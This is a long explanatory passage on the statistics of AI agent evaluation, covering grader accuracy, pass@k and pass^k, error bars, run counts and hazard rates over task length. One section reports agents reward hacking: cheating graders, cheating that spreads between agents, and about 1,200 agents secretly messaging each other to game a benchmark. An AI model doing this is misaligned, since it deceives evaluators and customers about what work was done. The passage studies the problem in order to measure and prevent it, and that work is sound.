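The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with most of these problems. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed code for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They judged 296 repairs of 95 issues written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each repair, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

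To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This is the correction formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad repair. If they accepted 5% of bad repairs, the adjusted rate would be 46%. The 68% is also uncertain. It is based on 47 repairs, so the true share could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the model's adjusted rate between about 43% and 63%.

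After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgment than on the tests. Maintainers rejected some repairs over style and the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the original fault. Even when METR counted any repair more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were still about half of the test scores.

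The tests seldom rejected a valid repair. Maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. Judged by what maintainers would accept, SWE-bench's tests therefore have high sensitivity but low specificity. For example, suppose an agent's repairs pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues, and maintainers would accept half of those and none of the rest. The tests have then passed 30 of the 70 unacceptable repairs, a specificity of only 57%.

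METR doesn't interpret this as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise after a first review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style, and newer models may also do better. Still, a 60% test score doesn't mean a 60% chance of getting usable code from one unattended run.

### Runs that pass without doing the task

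In some runs, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. This complicates the correction formula because the grader's specificity depends on the agent, falling when the agent looks for loopholes. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks honestly, and the grader makes no other errors. If one agent never cheats and the other gets a quarter of its failed runs past the grader, they score 60% and 70%. An evaluator who measured specificity on the honest agent would have no reason to doubt the second score.

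For measurement purposes, NIST counts a run as cheating if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. It warns that loopholes can make comparisons unfair to models that do what the instructions meant. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating only if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules expressly forbid. The same run can therefore count as cheating under NIST's definition and as a success under UK AISI's.

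One way to measure how often a grader wrongly passes a run is to set a task that an agent can't complete honestly. The true success probability is then zero, so every pass is a grader error. NIST describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

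On ordinary tasks, evaluators have to search the records. METR does this when it measures an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, six per task. Language models and a keyword search flag suspicious runs, and staff flag more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes before METR calculates the time horizon.

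The success rate depends on how the evaluator scores runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 succeed honestly, 30 fail and 10 cheat. The success rate is 70% if the cheating runs count as passes, 60% if they count as failures, and 67% if they are left out. METR left them out of its 2025 code study after finding that the agent had sometimes obtained the human solution. Leaving them out makes sense if the flaw in the test kept the agent from making an honest attempt. But it tends to overstate the success rate if the agent cheats more often on tasks it can't otherwise do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that this happens, since models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. An estimate of how often an agent will deliver the work should count cheating runs as failures, because the customer still doesn't have what they asked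 for.

Such searches miss some cases. UK AISI tested its own language-model monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. A person still needs to review less clear cases. Preventing cheating can take less effort than detecting it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of nearly 88%, without reducing honest success.

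Rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds results for further models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
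| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it's unclear whether it ranks above or below Gemini 4 Neon, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its definition is broad and includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, even when the agent isn't targeting the grader. An evaluator can't subtract these rates from a model's score on another benchmark, because the loopholes and checks are different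 there, but the rates can help in deciding how many of a model's passes to inspect.

A model's cheating rate also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer turned down a teammate's attempt. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions.

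Agents can also share information without the evaluator's knowledge. In July 2026, according to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to cheat its scoring. A fresh starting state therefore has to exclude other agents' work and messages as well as changes to the database. Otherwise one successful cheat can turn up in hundreds of runs, and the evaluator will count each one as separate evidence that the agent is reliable.

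## Repeating runs, and how many are needed

With a dependable grader, an evaluator can estimate an agent's success probability on a task by running the task many times and counting the successes. The same runs show how often the agent would succeed at least once in several tries, and how often in all of them.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. Then k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all succeed with probability p^k. Averaging over the tasks in a benchmark gives three measures:

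| Measure | Value for one task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | p | Will a single run succeed? |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | Will at least one of k runs succeed? |
| pass^k | p^k | Will all k runs succeed? |

When k = 1, all three measures are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can ever solve, and pass^k falls towards the share it never fails.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of estimating pass@k. The measure suits programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt. τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 for work like customer service, where many customers bring the same problem and each expects a solution the first time.

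### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs of a task, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^2. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% gives 36%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Counting pairs of runs avoids this bias. Five runs form ten pairs. Three of these contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10. Only one contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10.

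For n runs with c successes, the same counting gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. Any particular set of k runs is a fair sample of k runs, so it consists entirely of successes with probability exactly p^k. Averaging over all such sets doesn't change that expected value.

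An evaluator applies the formulas to each task and then averages the results. With five runs on each of three tasks, the calculation might look like this:

| Successes in five runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 53.3% | 63.3% | 43.3% |

Raising the observed success rate to the kth power can produce a large error when k is close to n. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task, so its true pass^20 is 12%. If an evaluator does 20 runs and raises the observed success rate to the 20th power, the average result is 26%. The unbiased estimate from 20 runs is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. It is correct on average but gives little information about a single task, so it is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

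### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li and colleagues applied these measures to Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of business tasks that includes the guest who wanted a quiet room. It has 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They tested 18 models with 20 runs per task, which comes to 10,140 runs for each model. The six models with the highest pass@1 produced these results:

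| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 as published | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

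GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Its pass@1 is within a point of Kimi-K3's, but its results are much more consistent. On three-quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in every run or failed in every run, much like agent A at the hotel. Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B, with mixed results on four-fifths of the tasks. It solved 93.89% of all tasks at least once, the highest pass@20 of any model, but only 13.4% every time.

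That 13.4% is lower than the published 17.60% because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed rate to the 20th power. They did so because the unbiased estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it can't distinguish between weak models. The unbiased pass^20 is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5's published figure already equals its own share of such tasks, so it apparently came from the unbiased estimator. GPT-6 Astra ranks second when the same estimator is used for all the models. Its gap to Claude Opus 5 is too small to be meaningful, but its lead over the other models is meaningful.

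The runs also differ because a language model plays the customer or employee and words its replies differently each time. This simulated user makes mistakes too, so some failures may have begun with it. In an audit of 19,390 of its follow-up messages, two other language models flagged 6.3% for claims without support in the task or the conversation, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. Li and colleagues also count technical errors as failures, which is reasonable for a customer-facing service but means a model's hosting can affect its score.

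### What the average can't tell you

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. The measured figure is 47.53% because the agent's successes are concentrated in tasks that it almost always solves.

In fact, spreading the probabilities out can never lower pass^k. Let m be the average of the success probabilities p across tasks. The claim is that the average of p^k is at least m^k, for any whole number k. To prove it, first compare p^k with a straight line that touches the curve at m:

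p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

Moving everything to the left and factoring gives

(p − m) × [p^(k−1) + p^(k−2)·m + … + m^(k−1) − k·m^(k−1)] ≥ 0

The bracket contains k terms, minus k copies of m^(k−1). If p is greater than m, each of the k terms is at least m^(k−1), so both factors are zero or positive. If p is less than m, each term is at most m^(k−1), so both factors are zero or negative. Either way, the product is not negative, which proves the inequality for one task. When the inequality is averaged over all the tasks, the last term on the right disappears because the average of p − m is zero, leaving m^k.

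For k = 2, the gap is the variance of p across tasks, which equals the average of p² minus m². Pass^k also can't exceed pass@1, because p^k can't exceed p. The two are equal only when the agent solves each task either always or never. An agent with a pass@1 of 66.5% could therefore have a pass^20 anywhere from 0.03% to 66.5%, and only repeated runs can show where it falls in that range.

Some evaluators report how close an agent comes to the upper limit. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. For 20 runs, the share of tasks solved every time divided by pass@1 is 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.23 for Kimi-K3. This ratio needs to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and always fails the rest has a ratio of 1.

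Pass^20 describes one request repeated 20 times, but a company usually gets 20 different requests. If they come at random from the same mix of tasks, the chance that the agent completes all of them is m^20. For Claude Opus 5 that is again 0.03%, and on average the agent would fail between six and seven of the 20. As with agent A at the hotel, a high pass^20 helps only if the company knows which tasks the agent can handle.

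### Uncertainty from the tasks and from the runs

A measured success rate can be wrong for two reasons. The evaluator may have drawn unusually easy or hard tasks, and the agent may have been lucky or unlucky on the tasks it got. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For T tasks with n runs each,

variance of the measured average = (V + W/n) / T

Here V is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate has roughly a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

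More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Going from one run per task to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. With the same assumptions, an evaluator who can afford 1,000 runs could spend them in these ways:

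| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error | Standard error if all runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 × 10 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 × 20 | 4.3 points | 1.6 points |

The last column shows a common mistake. An evaluator who treats all 1,000 results as independent will report the same small standard error in every case. But 20 runs of one refund resemble one another more than runs of 20 different refunds do, so they provide less information about refunds in general. Clustering the standard error by task corrects for this. When every task has the same number of runs, the clustered standard error is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

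The same applies when tasks come in groups, such as several refund requests built from one template. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when clustered by passage and 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent, so ignoring the groups made the result look about three times as precise as it was.

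The effect is even larger in Thinkingbox. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.91 points for Claude Opus 5's pass@1, calculated across tasks. Pooling its 10,140 runs as if they were independent would have given 0.47. Running each task once would have given about 2.1 points, so the other 9,633 runs reduced the error by only about 0.2 points. Running twice as many tasks once each would have reduced it to 1.5 points with a tenth as many runs. Repetition helped more with Kimi-K3, cutting the error from 2.2 points to 1.55, because more of that agent's variation is between runs of the same task. For both agents, the extra runs were still needed to show which tasks they could complete reliably.

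Whether to include V depends on the question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. If a hotel wants to know how an agent handles ten standard requests that make up all of its traffic, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and repeated runs are the right use of the budget. If it wants to know how the agent will handle new requests next month, it has to include V. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

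Published error bars don't always make clear which sources of variation they include. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone. Such an interval shows how much the score would vary if someone reran the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with a different set of similar tasks, which could be a good deal more.

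Repeated runs are more valuable when an evaluator compares two agents on the same tasks. A hard task tends to be hard for both agents, so comparing them task by task, called pairing, removes much of the variation between tasks. The remaining variation is mostly run-to-run chance, which averaging over more runs reduces. Wang found this pattern across most of the benchmarks he examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that each get about half the questions right must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance if the evaluator uses one answer per question and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

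These error bars also assume that averages follow a bell curve, which requires a fairly large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on them with fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that clustering doesn't fix this. The failure is most obvious when an agent succeeds in all 20 of its runs, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. For a single task, it is better to start by treating every value of p as equally likely, then update on the 20 successes, which gives a 95% probability that p is above 87%. For many tasks, the paper recommends a beta-binomial model, which extends this idea by letting each task have its own success probability around an overall average.

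The number of tasks, more than the number of runs, often limits the precision of a reliability estimate. In χ-Bench, the best agent's pass^3 of 18.7% has a 95% interval from about 11% to 28%. Running each case 20 times instead of three wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 75 cases.

### How much agents vary from run to run

The most extensive measurements come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. It ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher on its best pass through the tasks than on its worst. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one pass, and some of those improvements could be due to luck.

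With the temperature set to zero, the scores varied about as much as before, and one agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise because the evaluator would then be measuring a different agent from the one people will use.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also traced how runs that start identically diverge. In one task, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the other planned to check the source code more generally. The first looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

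A simple measure of instability is the share of tasks on which two identical runs give different results. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, compared agents with and without a simulated user. The user gave feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts were made under identical conditions. At temperature zero, one model's result changed from pass to fail or the reverse on 113 of 980 tasks. A second model's result changed on 104 of 820 tasks, and its score on one project dropped from 60% to 25%.

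Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected share of tasks on which two runs disagree is twice W. Thinkingbox's standard errors imply that two runs by GPT-6 Astra would disagree on about 7% of tasks, and two by Kimi-K3 on about 26%. An evaluator can therefore roughly estimate W by running a benchmark twice, before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

An overall score can be steady while many of the individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times, and its quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet the agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. These variations largely cancelled out in the overall score, but a user who gives the agent one of those 16 tasks still faces them.

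Repeated runs matter even more on hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave an agent operations research problems, such as scheduling and planning, three times each. On the hardest group of 34 problems, the average success rate was 13.7%. The agent solved 11 at least once but only one all three times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, one agent's three attempts at a task scored from 0 to 19 out of 28 points. Scores varied most on tasks that involve several applications. Two models had the same best single-run score of 0.80, but one of them couldn't reproduce it.

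A team choosing an agent may care about the quality of its results as well as whether they pass. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured quality on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored the resulting programs on a million flights that the agents had not seen. The score is the chance that a program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst combinations' average scores.

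With that much variation, a team that tries two combinations three times each would often choose the wrong one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of such comparisons. The number of runs needed follows from a standard approximation. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two agents, then each agent needs about

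16 × (σ/δ)² runs

to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the differences in the flight task, this comes to between 39 and 113 runs per combination. On SWE-bench Verified, where σ is typically 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine passes through the benchmark and a one-point difference about 36. Since each pass has 500 tasks, 36 passes means 18,000 runs for each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

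Getting a good result takes far fewer runs than finding the best agent. In the flight task, taking the best of three attempts, as judged on a separate set of flights, gave a median improvement of 0.0081 over a single attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first excluded runs that broke the task's rules about data. Only ten of the 312 runs did, but they included the seven highest scores. Without this step, picking the best score would tend to favor runs that broke the rules, so anyone relying on pass@k needs a check that catches them.

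### How many clean runs it takes to show high reliability

Suppose a hotel will let an agent work unsupervised only if it fails less than 1% of the time. How many runs without a failure would be enough evidence that it meets this limit?

If the agent's true failure rate is q, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. For q = 1%, this falls below 5% when n reaches 299, because 0.99^299 is about 0.0495. After 299 clean runs, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time or more would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. In general,

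n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole number. For small q this is close to 3/q, which gives an easy rule: after n runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

The cost depends on the task. A run by the best agent in χ-Bench cost $6.47 on average, and at that price the numbers are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Cost at $6.47 per run |
|---|---|---|
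| 10% | 29 | $188 |
| 5% | 59 | $382 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,935 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $19,378 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $193,815 |

Each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much to demonstrate as the last, but these sums are small for a company that handles thousands of insurance cases a month. Human grading is a bigger obstacle. If three trained people each spend 11 minutes on every result, as in the Remote Labor Index, grading 299 runs takes about 164 person-hours.

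The evaluator should also expect some good agents to fail the test. An agent that fails once in 200 runs comfortably meets the hotel's standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The evaluator has to decide in advance how many failures to allow, because adding runs after each failure until the agent passes lowers the confidence in the result below 95%.

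Rejecting an unreliable agent takes far fewer runs than confirming a reliable one. An agent that fails 10% of the time will usually fail within the first seven runs, and has only a 5% chance of completing 29 without a failure. It makes sense to test in stages, beginning with a few dozen runs and continuing only with the agents that pass.

These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. They are not independent if memory carries over from one run to the next, agents exchange messages, or a server fault affects a whole batch. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a company hosting a model can change the software behind it at any time. If the evaluator does all 299 runs in one afternoon, they all use that day's version, and finishing them without a failure is weak evidence about the reliability of a version released the following week.

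The conclusion from 299 clean runs also depends on how the evaluator chose the tasks. Repeating one booking change 299 times shows only that the agent is reliable at that change, while running 299 randomly drawn requests once each shows that its average failure rate across all the hotel's requests is below 1%. If the evaluator instead draws 30 requests at random and runs each ten times, all 300 runs could be clean even if the agent always fails on 9% of the hotel's requests, because a random draw of 30 would miss all of those about 6% of the time. A claim about the whole population therefore depends on the number of distinct tasks rather than runs, and many benchmarks have too few. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects and χ-Bench has 75, so neither could support a claim of 99% reliability across its kind of work, even for an agent that never failed.

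An evaluator also cannot run all the tasks first and then measure reliability on only the ones the agent always completed. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs, or 4,820 runs in total. Those runs would be strong evidence of a failure rate below 0.1% if the tasks had been chosen beforehand, but they were chosen because they had no failures, and some of them probably had none by luck. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will still complete it 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. To measure Claude Opus 5's reliability on those 241 tasks, someone would have to run them again and count only the new results.

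More runs can't make up for faulty tasks or grader errors either. If one task in 100 has a wrong answer key, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time, however many runs the evaluator does. Before paying for 3,000 runs, it is worth having someone read every task the agent fails repeatedly, because at that level of reliability the task is quite likely to be at fault.

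## How errors add up over many steps

Running a whole task hundreds of times is expensive, especially if each run takes hours. Testing single steps is much cheaper, and evaluators can use an agent's accuracy on one step to calculate its probability of completing the whole task. The calculation is simple, but it relies on assumptions that agents often violate.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent has to get every one of them right, and each step succeeds with probability s regardless of what happened at the others. Then

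success probability = s^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent needs to get about 99.9% of steps right (0.9^(1/100)).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

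Solving for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level, n = ln(level) / ln(s). At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693, a tenfold increase in length from a gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress on short tests can therefore seem to stall while the tasks an agent can finish are still getting much longer.

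### A half-life for agents

Many tasks have no natural list of steps, so researchers often measure length by the time a human expert would need. Take a task of t minutes and cut it into n equal pieces, each with a failure chance of λt/n. The success probability is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get smaller. Here λ is the hazard rate, the chance of fatal failure per minute of task length, given that the run has not yet failed. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then e^(−λh) = 0.5, so λ = ln(2)/h. Substituting this gives

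success probability = 0.5^(t/h)

The length h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability, so an agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance on a two-hour task. The same agent can reach 80% only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of up to nine minutes, and 99% on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

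Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this formula roughly fits METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in those data, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. The formula then gives an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, whereas METR estimated that the agent reached 80% on 15-minute tasks. Ord drew his curves over METR's and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that they fit about equally well, although his have one adjustable number and METR's have two.

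If the hazard is constant, an agent that has worked correctly for six hours is just as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just begun. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant hazard would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

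The human experts in METR's data did better on long tasks than this formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the formula predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

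The agents' results didn't quite fit either. A constant hazard makes the 80% length about a third of the 50% length. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was a quarter to a sixth. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, allows for this:

success probability = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life formula. The hazard falls with task length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

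In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis after another researcher fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data. The estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model. Most agents were near 0.6, while humans were at 0.37. For an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, the difference is considerable:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
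|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

METR's curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its estimate of the longest task agents can complete with 99% reliability is about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows the true length.

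A mix of easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall, even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate would be 73% on half-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 73% at half an hour would give 28% at two hours and 0.6% at eight. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

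Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that results from one run per task aren't enough to tell whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. If tasks differ by a fixed multiplier on their hazard rate, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 can come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or any higher number.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once, so pass^2 at one hour should equal pass@1 at two hours. If pass^2 is higher, the hazard is rising. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people,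 none of the ten showed a clear rise.

These estimates also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on 100 chains of simple arithmetic, running each chain eight times. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. Real tasks may behave differently, but a long task can evidently be harder from its first step. A plot of success against length can't distinguish this from a risk of failure that rises during the task.

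### Steps of unequal difficulty

When steps are independent but not equally hard, the probability of completing the task is the product of each step's success probability. Raising the average to the power of the number of steps overestimates it. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of success at each of 99 steps and a 60% chance at one step, reading a badly scanned invoice. Its average step accuracy is 99.5%, which suggests a 61% chance of completing the task, but the true figure is 54%. Making the other 99 steps perfect would raise this only to 60%, while improving the invoice step to 90% would raise it to about 82%.

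Step accuracy can also change over the course of a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older or smaller models on artificial tasks with up to 32 steps. Of three curve shapes, s^n, which assumes the same accuracy s at each of n steps, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so a good fit doesn't mean that step accuracy is constant.

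The formula greatly overestimated the agent's success on one of these tasks, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain and could find each link only by inspecting the previous one. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, so testing only those lengths would have revealed no failures. With eight links, it succeeded 87% of the time. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

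Calculating task success from the average step accuracy of several agents can also underestimate their average success rate. Mittal reports a mean step accuracy of 0.61 and a projected success rate of 42% on eight-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%. The projection makes sense only as an average over models and tasks with very different accuracies, where a few near-perfect combinations keep the result high. As with pass^k, raising each accuracy to a power and then averaging gives a larger number than averaging first.

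### Errors that come together

Suppose the hotel's agent reads a booking's rate correctly in 95% of runs and charges the right fee in 95% of runs. If the fee is wrong only when the agent has misread the rate, both errors occur in the same runs, so the agent gets both steps right in 95% of runs, not the roughly 90% that multiplying would give. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the extreme cases for two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the probability that both succeed is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one of them succeeds in each run.

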